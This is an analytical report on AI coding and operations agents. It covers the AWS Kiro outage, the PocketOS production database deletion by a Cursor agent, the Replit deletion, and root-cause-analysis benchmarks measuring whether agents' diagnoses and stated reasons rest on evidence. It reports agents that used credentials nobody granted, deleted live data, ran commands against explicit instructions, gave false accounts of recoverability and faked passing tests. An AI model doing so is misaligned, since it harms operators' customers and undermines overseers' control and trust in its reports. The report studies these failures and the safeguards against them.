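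Amazon's wording for the new peer review rule refers to access, not to individual commands. If a colleague only approves an engineer's request to enter the production system, an agent working under that engineer's role could still delete the environment afterwards. If a colleague has to approve each command, a person would read it before it runs, and a reviewer who saw a request to delete a live environment would probably have stopped it. The Stack notes that Amazon did not define a "peer" or say whether the rule covers access by an agent.

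Peer review does not change how Kiro selects a repair either, and it works only if people do it. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that colleagues rely on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". TechTarget reports that in a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

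### The retail outages of March 2026

Three weeks after its first rebuttal, Amazon published a second, about its shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had suffered four high-severity incidents in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checkout, prices and account information for six hours. These failures did far more damage than the one in December. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports of 120,000 lost orders from an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million from another on 5 March.

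A briefing for a 10 March meeting, obtained by the Financial Times, described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. CNBC and the Financial Times both reported that the reference to AI was deleted before the meeting. The two versions of the document don't show whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed something embarrassing.

Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. But by Amazon's own description, the tool's advice was a step between the outdated page and the engineer's action. The denial about AI-written code does not contradict the briefing either,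 because an engineer can make an "AI-assisted" change by acting on an AI's advice.

In this case, a person came between the AI and the production system, but the mistake still reached production. Amazon was also able to trace the advice to its source, but it has not publicly traced Kiro's choice in December. An engineer who had seen the page and its date alongside the advice would have had reason to doubt it.

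Amazon says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions, but Amazon's post does not list them. One disputed claim is that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relayed this as fact. Amazon denied it to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, and said in its post that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

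However, Canadian Occupational Safety reports that internal documents describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical retail systems, with additional approvals, fuller documentation and automated checks. The two accounts are consistent if the reset covers every change to those systems, whether a person or AI wrote it. An engineer who used AI to change one of them would then face a new approval requirement, as would an engineer who didn't.

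### Which user made the error

In the December interruption, "user error" could refer to the actions of several people. The engineer worked under an access role that was too broad, but in a large company somebody else often sets up such roles. Another person may have decided that agents could run with their operators' permissions. According to Gizmodo, managers had also set a goal for 80% of developers to use AI for coding every week. In Svoboda's terms, Kiro was the actor, the engineer was the delegator and the role was part of the authorisation mechanism. Amazon has not publicly named anyone as accountable for letting an agent work this way.

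Calling the event an AI error would leave the same gap, since Kiro cannot answer to anyone. But it would shift scrutiny from an engineer and a role to a product that Amazon sells, and customers might want to know whether Kiro could do the same to them. Amazon therefore has a commercial reason to prefer calling it user error. The newspaper's anonymous sources may also have had motives, because some engineers resented the pressure to use Kiro instead of rival tools.

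### The records that would settle it

Amazon probably has, or could produce, most of the evidence needed to resolve the December dispute.

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Log of commands sent to the environment, with identities and times | Whether Kiro deleted it, and how long the service was down |
| The engineer's instructions and the material Kiro read | Whether the engineer asked for a deletion, and whether Kiro could tell that the system was live |
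| Kiro's settings and any prompts the engineer answered | Whether a person saw the command before it ran |
| History of the role and the approval rule in force | Who made the role too broad, and whether the engineer broke a rule or was exempt from it |
| Repeated runs of the same version of Kiro on the same inputs | How often the agent chooses deletion |

Kiro's reasoning trace would help suggest what to test in those repeated runs, but it could not settle the matter alone. The same is true of the agent's own explanation in the case of PocketOS, a company whose database an AI agent deleted.

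Amazon wrote an internal review of the interruption but had not made it public when the story broke, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The company publishes a full post-mortem for only about one incident a year, The Stack found. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, created its entry on the interruption, *Incident 1442* (2026), in April. The entry lists four articles and Amazon's rebuttal as its sources, but no logs or internal review. Its date for the interruption, 15 December, is approximate.

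## The PocketOS database deletion and the agent's own account of it

PocketOS is a small company that provides software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted its production database. Outsiders know more about this incident than about the one at AWS, because PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day and the hosting company, Railway, replied the following Tuesday. Crane also published the agent's explanation of what it had done, which he called a confession.

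### Nine seconds and two days

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it found a credential that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a storage area on Railway's servers.

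To do that, the agent needed a token for Railway's API. An API lets programs send commands to a service, and a token works like a password. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete data. The agent sent Railway a single command, "volumeDelete", with the volume's ID. The API required no confirmation, and the command deleted the production database within nine seconds.

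The deletion also removed the backups that PocketOS could see, because Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, as its documentation stated. The newest backup Crane could still use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies that used PocketOS had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

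More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it on Sunday. Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, and that PocketOS has all its data back. Tom's Hardware describes the restoration as "apparently in full".

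PocketOS's customers waited about two days for the restoration. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both told ABC News that it took 30 minutes once they were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). But Crane's post says he had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and that Cooper had replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible".

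Press accounts contain errors that affect who appears responsible. Smith's *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) says the agent found an AWS key, but the command, which Crane and Abdelwahab both reproduce, went to Railway with a Railway token. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure, whereas Crane says he had it working in staging. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026) describes Cursor as "operated by Anthropic", and Leib calls it Railway's editor. Cursor's actual maker is Anysphere, a separate company, as the Australian Computer Society (ACS) reports.

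### A confession written afterwards

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether staging and production shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. It quoted a safety rule from its instructions and added, "you never asked me to delete anything". Crane presents this answer as "the agent on the record, in writing".

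The answer is better understood as a new piece of text. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what should come next in the text it has. When Crane asked his question, the model composed a reply to fit text that would have included the agent's instructions, at least some of the commands it had run and their results, and the question itself. It had no stored record of its reasons, apart from any reasoning text it had written at the time. The reply may still be accurate, because the model was working from much of the same material as when it deleted the volume. But it could have written a very similar apology if something else had led it to delete the volume.

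The safety rule, as the agent quoted it, forbids destructive commands in git, a program that manages versions of code, unless the user requests them. A request to Railway is not a git command, so the agent had not broken the rule as worded. The agent argued that deleting a volume was "far worse than a force push", one of the git commands the rule lists. That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but it does not show that the agent considered the rule before acting.

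The apology Crane published also omits the token. An investigator who had only the apology would not learn that the agent had searched for a credential nobody had given it, which is the most important fact about its permissions.

What the apology does offer is a list of claims to check against other records.

| The agent's claim | Record that could confirm it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
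| Nobody asked for a deletion | Crane's instructions | Whether their wording made a deletion seem reasonable |
| It did not check the volume or read the documentation | Action log of commands, files and web pages | Whether checking would have changed its choice |
| Its rules forbade the deletion | The rules in force that day | Whether they influenced the agent at all |
| It assumed only staging would be affected | Reasoning text from before the command, if Cursor kept it | Whether the assumption led to the deletion |

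If the log shows that the agent made no checks, the investigator can conclude without relying on the apology that the agent had not reached evidence closure. The investigator could also rerun the agent with the volume clearly labelled as production to test whether the assumption about staging mattered. Crane's post includes the command and the apology but not the full log, so outsiders cannot check the log or rerun the agent. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised readers to be skeptical of the details because some came from the chatbot itself.

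The apologetic tone is not evidence of insight either, since other agents have apologised after doing damage. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code apologised in September after deleting 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

An earlier case shows that such statements can be factually wrong. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, admitted running unauthorised commands, ignoring an instruction to wait for human approval, and panicking when its queries came back empty. A log could confirm that the queries came back empty, but not that the agent panicked. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one anyway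 and it worked. If he had trusted the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* reports that Replit's chief executive later called the deletion "unacceptable".

### Who could have prevented the deletion

In Svoboda's terms, Crane had delegated a task in staging, and nobody had delegated authority over production. Railway's API carried out the command anyway because it checked only whether the token was valid. PocketOS, Railway, Anysphere and Anthropic each had a way to prevent the deletion.

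Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") that much of the online reaction blamed Crane. PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read, and it relied on backups that, according to Railway's documentation, would be deleted with the volume. ACS reports that when critics said Crane had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". That fairly describes the task he set, but companies keep credentials out of easy reach because someone might find them. PocketOS could have stored the token where the agent had no access, and a recent copy of the data with another company would have limited the harm.

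In Crane's defence, he had picked a leading model and written safety rules for it, and Railway had not warned him how much the token could do. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process steered users towards a token with more access than they needed, but says narrower ones were available. Those might not have helped, because the ones he describes for a customer's own scripts are limited to a workspace, project or environment, not to a type of operation. A token for managing a live website's domains would need access to production, and it might then still be able to delete the volume there.

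Volumes deleted in Railway's dashboard remained recoverable for 48 hours, but deletions through the API took effect at once. The simplest remedy was for Railway to apply the same recovery window to both. The difference had already affected a human customer, who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April and asked for help in the Railway forum thread *Postgress volume lost*. An employee replied that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, as the documentation notes.

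Within days of the incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. If it had done so earlier, Crane could have undone the deletion on Friday afternoon, and so could the customer in the 13 April case. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI", and Railway can answer that its API carried out a request made with a valid token. It can also answer that customers' scripts depend on commands running without confirmation prompts, but a delay doesn't require a prompt.

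The delay does not cover data deleted from inside a database. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data this way asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards cover the loss of a whole volume. An agent that found a database password instead of a Railway token could still do lasting damage.

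The case against Anysphere is based on what it promised. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from destroying production environments. He also cites a December 2025 incident in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. Cursor could have required a person to approve any command that used a credential from outside the task.

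Such a filter is hard to build because the deletion looked much like any other web request, and only one word in it was dangerous. Crane does not say which approval settings he was using. If he had switched the prompts off, he would bear more of the responsibility. It is also unclear which settings were in use in the Kiro incident at AWS.

Anthropic's model chose to search for a token and delete the volume. The company could have trained and tested it more thoroughly to stop and check with the user when a task seems to require an irreversible action or a credential it wasn't given. But Anthropic did not decide which files the agent could read or what the token could do, and training can make bad choices rarer without ruling them out. In the Hacker News thread *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, the commenter maxbond makes a similar point about written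 instructions, calling them an administrative control and not an engineering one.

Crane criticized Cursor and Railway and left the model's responsibility for a later article. But, as with Kiro, weak barriers do not explain the agent's choice, and Anthropic is responsible for explaining it.

PocketOS and Railway could apply the most dependable controls, because keeping a token out of the agent's reach or delaying a deletion works whatever the model decides to do. They therefore bear more of the responsibility, though not all of it. The rental companies had bought their software from PocketOS, which chose the host and the coding tool, so PocketOS is the obvious party to answer to them, even if it can then seek redress from its suppliers. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers.

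### The range of such incidents

Halamish and Tokarev collected similar cases for the security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026). Their 7,246 public records, from September 2023 to May 2026, came from incident databases, research, the security press and online forums. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They count 344 verified cases of damage to organisations, including 188 in which an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker.

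Deletions are the largest group, with 65 incidents. Another 30 took a service offline or caused physical disruption, and 19 cost money, for example when an agent stuck in a loop ran up a $47,000 bill. In 23 others the damage was hard to see, as when an agent invented records or faked a passed test.

Nobody can calculate from this collection how often agents cause harm, because Halamish and Tokarev have no figure for the total number of tasks agents carried out. They also acknowledge that many organisations keep incidents quiet. They found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, but more people were using agents by then, and more may have been reporting failures.

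The counts are uncertain because the study's three main categories add up to 218 incidents, not 188, and the study does not explain the difference. Its entry on PocketOS reports that some recent data was permanently lost, although Railway had announced a full recovery a month earlier. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells Agent Guardian, which *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) promotes as a response.

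## Experiments on whether an agent's diagnosis rests on evidence

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had, by its own account, guessed that the deletion would affect only the test copy. That guess was wrong, but an agent can also guess correctly. Its diagnosis then matches the fault, and only the action log shows that the agent never made the observations needed to justify it.

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a run. The slowest tenth of requests to an online shop's product catalogue had gone from about 2 milliseconds or more to at least 4 seconds, and the logs contained no relevant errors. The agent correctly reported an artificial delay in the catalogue's code, but it never opened the code, where one function contained an instruction to sleep for three seconds.

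This is enough for someone who only wants to know the kind of fault, but whoever repairs it has to remove the instruction, and the agent does not know where it is. In another run, an agent correctly reported that a login service was using the wrong port number to reach its database. It had confirmed that port 34001 refused connections but had not looked up the right port, which was 3306. If it had tried to correct the setting, it would have had to guess again.

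Lucky guesses also inflate an agent's record, which an organisation may use to decide how much authority to give it. Google's nightly tests help to expose these guesses by grading the investigation separately from the proposed repair. Agents that write software have the same problem. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study in which 0.5% to 23.2% of passing runs, depending on the model, had reached the correct code by a chaotic or unverified route.

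### Frozen failures

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, built Cloud-OpsBench to evaluate both an agent's diagnosis and the investigation behind it. They used two demonstration systems made of microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another. OnlineBoutique is an online shop with 11 microservices, and TrainTicket is a railway booking site with 41. Both run on Kubernetes, software that starts, connects and restarts programs across a group of machines.

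The benchmark covers 57 types of fault, including wrong port numbers, memory leaks and slow networks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro drafted a plan for each case, and software planted the fault in a live test system. A separate agent then verified that the fault was active and had caused the expected failure, because Kubernetes can work around a fault before anyone notices it. Of 800 plans, 754 passed.

The same planted fault can behave differently each time, which would make a comparison between agents unfair. Wang and colleagues therefore ran twelve diagnostic tools on the broken system during each failure and stored the results, on average 599 per case for OnlineBoutique and 1,708 for TrainTicket. An agent that requests a service's logs receives the stored logs from that failure, so all agents investigate the same incident, but each chooses what to look at.

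The agent receives a description of the symptom, a list of possible components and a list of possible fault types. It must return one component and one fault type. The lists make guessing easier than it would be in a real outage, where nobody supplies the options.

Wang and colleagues tested eleven models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and five models from Alibaba's Qwen family. In the main experiment, each model could take up to 20 steps.

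### Measuring accuracy and evidence closure

The main measure of accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent names both the right component and the right fault type:

JRA = (1/N) Σⱼ 1[Ĉⱼ = Cⱼ* and F̂ⱼ = Fⱼ*]

JRA stands for joint root cause analysis accuracy, and N is the number of cases. In case j, Cⱼ* and Fⱼ* are the true component and fault type, and Ĉⱼ and F̂ⱼ are the agent's answers. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

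To score the investigation, annotators drew up an evidence graph for each case:

Dⱼ* = ⟨Mⱼ*, φⱼ*, ≺ⱼ*, Qⱼ*⟩

Here Mⱼ* is the set of milestones, the facts an agent should establish. The formula φⱼ* specifies which combinations of milestones are sufficient, ≺ⱼ* specifies which milestones should come before others, and Qⱼ* lists the tool results that establish each one. A graph has three milestones on average, with about three ways to establish each. Two practitioners reviewed every graph, which led to changes in 9.4% of the graphs.

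The paper works through a case in which OnlineBoutique's currency service stopped receiving requests. Kubernetes decides where to send requests by matching labels. The service was looking for programs with two labels, but the running program had only one of them. The formula for this case is

φ = M₁ ∧ [M₄ ∨ (M₂ ∧ M₃)]

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". M₁ is the fact that the service has no program attached to it, M₂ is the labels it looks for, and M₃ is the labels the program has. M₄ is a configuration file that contains both sets of labels, so reading it can replace M₂ and M₃.

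Milestone coverage, MC, measures how much of the formula an agent has completed. Each established milestone counts as 1 and each missing one as 0. An "and" takes the average of its parts and an "or" takes the highest. An agent that establishes M₁ and M₂ but never checks the program's labels gets

MC = [1 + max(0, (1 + 0)/2)]/2 = 0.75

The evidence closure rate, ECR, is the share of cases in which coverage is complete:

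ECR = (1/N) Σⱼ 1[MCⱼ = 1]

The agent in this example has not reached closure, even if it correctly reports mismatched labels, because it has seen only one side of the mismatch. The software calculates these scores only from the tool calls and their results, so a persuasive explanation cannot raise them. Making extra checks does not lower the agent's scores.

### A payment failure and a read-only database

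In one TrainTicket case, users report that payments are failing. The cause is a database that has become read-only, so programs cannot add or change records. Wang and colleagues outline how an agent could find this cause. The agent starts at the payment service and looks up the services it depends on. One is the order service, which the users did not mention. The agent requests that service's logs and finds the decisive clue, that the database is rejecting writes.

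An agent might stop there, but the log leaves two matters open. Many TrainTicket services share a database, and agents sometimes blame the service that logged an error instead of the database that caused it. The log also does not reveal how the database is configured. Wang and colleagues do not print the evidence graph for this case, but a simple version in their notation would be

φ = M₁ ∧ M₂ ∧ M₃

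with M₁ for the link between the payment and order services, M₂ for the rejected writes and M₃ for the database's own read-only setting. An agent that stopped at the log could give the correct answer with a coverage of 2/3 and no closure.

The missing check could lead to the wrong repair. Restarting the order service would not help. Making the database writable might solve the problem, but administrators sometimes make a database read-only on purpose, for example to keep a standby copy identical to the main one. If the order service had connected to such a copy by mistake, the right repair would be to redirect it to the main database. Making the copy writable could leave the company with two conflicting sets of orders.

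### How often correct answers lacked evidence

GLM-5.1 had the highest accuracy on OnlineBoutique, at 0.78, and GPT-5 had the highest on TrainTicket, at 0.68. The eleven models averaged 0.59 on OnlineBoutique and 0.49 on TrainTicket. GPT-5 also scored 0.68 on OnlineBoutique. It gave a correct diagnosis with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of the OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of the TrainTicket cases. Dividing these figures by its accuracy shows that about 49% of its correct answers on OnlineBoutique and 43% on TrainTicket lacked full evidence.

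The table divides all of GPT-5's cases into four groups. The figures for correct answers with complete evidence and wrong answers with incomplete evidence come from subtracting published figures.

| GPT-5's diagnosis and evidence | OnlineBoutique | TrainTicket |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, evidence complete | 35% | 39% |
| Correct, evidence incomplete | 33% | 29% |
| Wrong, evidence complete | 4% | 2% |
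| Wrong, evidence incomplete | 28% | 30% |

When GPT-5 had collected all the evidence it needed (evidence closure), its diagnosis was right about 90% of the time on OnlineBoutique and 96% on TrainTicket. When evidence was missing, it was right about half the time. Evidence closure therefore helps show whether to trust GPT-5's diagnosis, but it is less useful for weaker models. Qwen3-14B, a small model, was right in only about 60% of the OnlineBoutique cases and 54% of the TrainTicket cases where it had complete evidence.

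Wang and colleagues read 100 runs in which GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen3.5-27B gave the correct answer with incomplete evidence, and found that most were not lucky guesses. In 73, the agent had found a revealing log message or event but stopped without checking the setting or component behind it. In 22, the evidence fitted several faults and the agent guessed one of them. In the other five, the agent had established the cause by a valid route that the annotators had missed.

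Relying on messages that reveal the cause works only when a fault produces them. GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 89% of TrainTicket's medium-difficulty faults but reached closure in only 24% of them. It solved none of the hard faults, which involve overloaded processors and slow or unreliable networks. These faults leave no message that names the cause, and healthy services slow down along with the faulty one.

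GPT-5 also tended to stop early, after 5.6 steps on average on OnlineBoutique. GLM-5.1 took 7.8 steps and reached closure in 65% of cases, compared with GPT-5's 39%. Qwen3-8B took 15.8 steps but reached closure in only 19% of cases, because nearly half its tool calls repeated earlier ones.

The software around the model greatly affects the results. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in a simple loop and then in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with up to 50 tool calls in each. With Codex, closure on TrainTicket rose from 38% to 81% and accuracy from 55% to 67%, while the model processed about 60% more text. An operator can therefore get much better evidence from the same model if it accepts a longer investigation.

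### From the cause to the symptom

The OpenRCA benchmark has 335 failures from a telecom system, a bank and an online marketplace, and it grades only the final answer. In June 2026, Fang, Yang and colleagues published a successor, *OpenRCA 2.0*, with 500 cases that also include the path by which each fault led to the symptom. They knew which fault had been planted, so they could follow its effects forward and verify each step, which is easier than working backwards from the symptom.

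On average, the eleven models tested found the exact set of faulty services in only 20.7% of cases. They named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5% of all cases, so roughly one in five diagnoses that named a correct service lacked such a path. GPT-5's share on Cloud-OpsBench was larger, but many of that benchmark's graphs require the agent to inspect the faulty setting itself as well as show how the failure spread.

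The gap between 76.0% and 20.7% may be more worrying for repairs. An agent that names one faulty service may also have blamed a healthy one or missed a second fault, so acting on its diagnosis could disrupt the healthy service or leave the second fault unfixed.

Better models may not solve this by themselves. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 runs on another set of planted faults. When they replaced Qwen3.5-Plus with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same agent software, accuracy in finding the faulty service rose from 79.2% to 90.0%. They also scored how well each agent reconstructed the links along which the fault had spread, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. Among correct diagnoses, this score barely changed, from 0.66 with Qwen to 0.67 with Sonnet. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so an operator would want to see it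 repeated.

### How investigations go wrong

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, ran five models on all 335 cases of the original OpenRCA, for 1,675 runs. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS 120B and Solar Pro 2. Depending on the model, only 3.9% to 12.5% of diagnoses were fully correct. Kim and colleagues identified twelve types of failure, and a single run could have several.

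In 71.2% of runs, the agent interpreted the data in a way that the values did not support. In 63.9%, it skipped a relevant component or measurement, for example by checking processor load but not the network. It mistook a symptom for the cause in 39.9% and failed to check a finding against another source in 18.6%. The two most common failures occurred in more than half of every model's runs, so Kim and colleagues attribute them mainly to the agent software that all five models shared.

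*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026) simplified the task to isolate the models' reasoning, giving them ready-made alerts and a map of the system. The study ran 48,000 simulated scenarios with six open models: Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3, two sizes of Qwen 3, Command R+ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 then searched 3,073 of the resulting traces for sixteen types of reasoning failure, including invented evidence and causes that came after their supposed effects.

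Four types were most clearly associated with wrong answers: the agent settled on one explanation too early, repeated itself without making progress, chose its evidence arbitrarily, or kept a belief that later evidence contradicted. A correct answer was at least 45% less likely when one of these was present. They may not have caused all the errors, because a difficult case could produce both a muddled trace and a wrong answer. The judgements also depend partly on the models' written reasoning, which may not faithfully reflect how they reached their answers.

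Lu and colleagues sort failures by whether the agent never collected the decisive evidence, misread it, or overrode it with unsupported reasoning. Qwen3.5-Plus failed mostly through omissions, and in 68.3% of its failures it claimed that a fault had spread between two services without testing the link. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the same in 54.0% of its failures, but its most common mistake, in 86.0%, was misreading which side of a connection a measurement described. If stronger models tend to fail by misreading evidence, checking that they collected it will catch fewer of their errors.

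### Results on newer models

Several of these models date from 2025, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 are weaker than the best models available in December 2026. The accuracy scores probably understate what an agent can do today.

Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, tested GPT-5.2 on the original OpenRCA. The model fully solved 14.1% of the cases from one of the marketplace's two installations. The score rose to 35.9% when the researchers gave the model rules, derived from its failures on the other installation, about which measurements distinguish one fault from another.

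Gopal and Krishnan had also told the model to follow a five-step procedure: list the anomalies, group them, analyse each group, select a cause and review the choice. Removing the procedure raised the score in all three comparisons, although the differences could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 seems to have needed knowledge of the particular system more than a method. They cite a similar result for RCAFlow, another diagnostic agent, which solved 34.5% of the marketplace cases with its knowledge base and 10.1% without it.

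### Planted faults and experts' shortcuts

Planted faults are simpler than most real ones, so *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) warns that existing benchmarks may overstate how well diagnostic methods work. The study planted 9,152 faults to build a harder test and kept only 1,430 validated cases.

Each case in Cloud-OpsBench has one fault, and the benchmark leaves out faults that require evidence from long before the incident. It would have excluded Microsoft's November outage, which was caused by an update from July. Because planted faults are simpler, agents will probably be less accurate in real outages. But this simplicity does not explain the missing evidence, since agents skipped checks even though every observation they needed was available.

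Real incidents are harder to score. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, a summary of each incident and compared the predicted cause with the engineers' account. The scores were modest, but they measure similarity of wording. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can resemble the engineers' account and still name the wrong cause. The models also had no tools, so the experiment did not test how an agent gathers evidence.

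Another objection is that experts take shortcuts too. An engineer who sees "read-only" in a log may go straight to the database, and will often be right. Wang and colleagues give no results for human engineers, so nobody can say whether GPT-5's 33.1% is worse than normal practice. They defend their standard by arguing that whoever makes a repair needs to inspect the faulty component directly. This is convincing when the repair changes a particular setting, but less so for emergency measures such as moving traffic elsewhere, which engineers use before they know the cause.

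An engineer who skips a check may also be relying on knowledge that no log contains, such as a colleague's remark that he was moving the database that night. An agent without that knowledge has less reason to skip the check. If many companies use the same agent, a bad shortcut can recur in all their systems.

### An evidence check before a repair

Software outside the model could compare an agent's diagnosis with its action log and release the repair only if the log contains the necessary observations. The software could not use the evidence graphs in Cloud-OpsBench directly, because annotators drew them up knowing which fault had been planted. In a live outage nobody knows the fault, but the software could start from the agent's claim. If the agent reported a read-only database, the software would look up the observations needed to support that diagnosis. If it had no entry for a diagnosis,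 it would send that diagnosis to a person.

For the payment failure, the software might require the following before it lets the agent make the database writable.

| Requirement | Condition in the action log |
|---|---|
| Direct observation | A tool has read the database's own setting, and the value is "read-only" |
| Connection to the symptom | The dependency map links payments to this database, and a service on that route has logged rejected writes |
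| Order in time | The setting changed before the first payment failed |
| Other explanations | The database is not a standby copy, and its disk is not full |
| Fresh evidence | A tool has read the setting again within the last minute |

Riddell and colleagues recommend three of these checks: that the evidence is sufficient, that causes come before effects and that the explanation agrees with the map of the system. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) shows how to make such conditions exact. One of its datasets has 103 cases with 661 checkpoints, nearly all with a numerical condition, such as an error count above a certain value. An agent has to match the number, not just mention the measurement. Microsoft's planned guard would check whether evidence is current and corroborated, and a list of such conditions for each diagnosis would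 also check whether it is the right evidence.

GPT-5's results give a rough estimate of how much it would help to require complete evidence before a repair. If GPT-5 had repaired every fault it diagnosed, it would have acted on a wrong diagnosis in 32 of every 100 cases on either system. Requiring complete evidence first would have reduced that to 4 on OnlineBoutique and 2 on TrainTicket. It would also have blocked repairs based on correct diagnoses in 33 of every 100 cases on OnlineBoutique and 29 on TrainTicket. Many of these repairs would only be delayed, because the software could show the agent which observation is missing. A real check would probably perform differently, since it would compare the evidence with the fault the agent claims instead of the true fault, and engineers would have to write the lists without knowing what will fail.

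Lu and colleagues tested a similar prototype, DiagGuard. It gives the agent an overview of the available data before the first query and tells the agent to audit itself before it begins and before it answers. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points across all fourteen combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. On one benchmark, the overview and the self-audit each added about four points alone, and together they added nine, raising accuracy from 43.5% to 52.5%. The cost per incident rose from 9 to 16 cents, which is far less than an outage costs.

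But DiagGuard relies on the model to check its own work, and Lu and colleagues measured diagnoses, not repairs. On another benchmark, the share of runs in which the model claimed an untested link between services fell only from 57.3% to 44.7%, and misreadings did not fall significantly. Kim and colleagues had less success with instructions alone. When they warned Claude Sonnet 4 about the common failures, it acknowledged the warnings in its reasoning trace but still made the same mistakes. Separate software can withhold the repair whether or not the model follows instructions.

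The check can also prevent some misreadings by reading the values itself. A database setting is either read-only or not, which leaves little to interpret. A slow network is much harder to put on a list, because many services slow down at once and no single reading identifies the source. GPT-5 solved none of TrainTicket's slow-network faults, so the check should send repairs for these to an engineer.

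## Experiments on whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

An agent can reach evidence closure and still choose a repair for some other reason. Suppose an agent reads every relevant measurement from a slow database and also finds an engineer's old note that a restart fixed a similar fault in January. It proposes a restart, and its reasoning trace cites only the measurements. The engineer on duty cannot tell from the trace whether the agent based its proposal on the measurements or the note. If the agent relied on the note, it might propose the same restart even when the measurements point to a different fault.

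Researchers investigate this by changing a model's input, by examining the activity inside the model, and by replaying real incidents with altered facts.

### Adding a hint and looking for it in the trace

The simplest test requires only repeated runs of the same model. The engineer could run the agent on the stored measurements 100 times without the note and 100 times with it. If the agent proposes a restart in 30 runs without the note and 80 with it, the note accounts for about 50 of the 80 restarts. If only 20 of the 80 traces mention the note, then the note changed the proposal without appearing in the trace in roughly 30 or more runs. The engineer cannot tell which runs those were, because the agent would have proposed a restart in some of the 80 even without the note.

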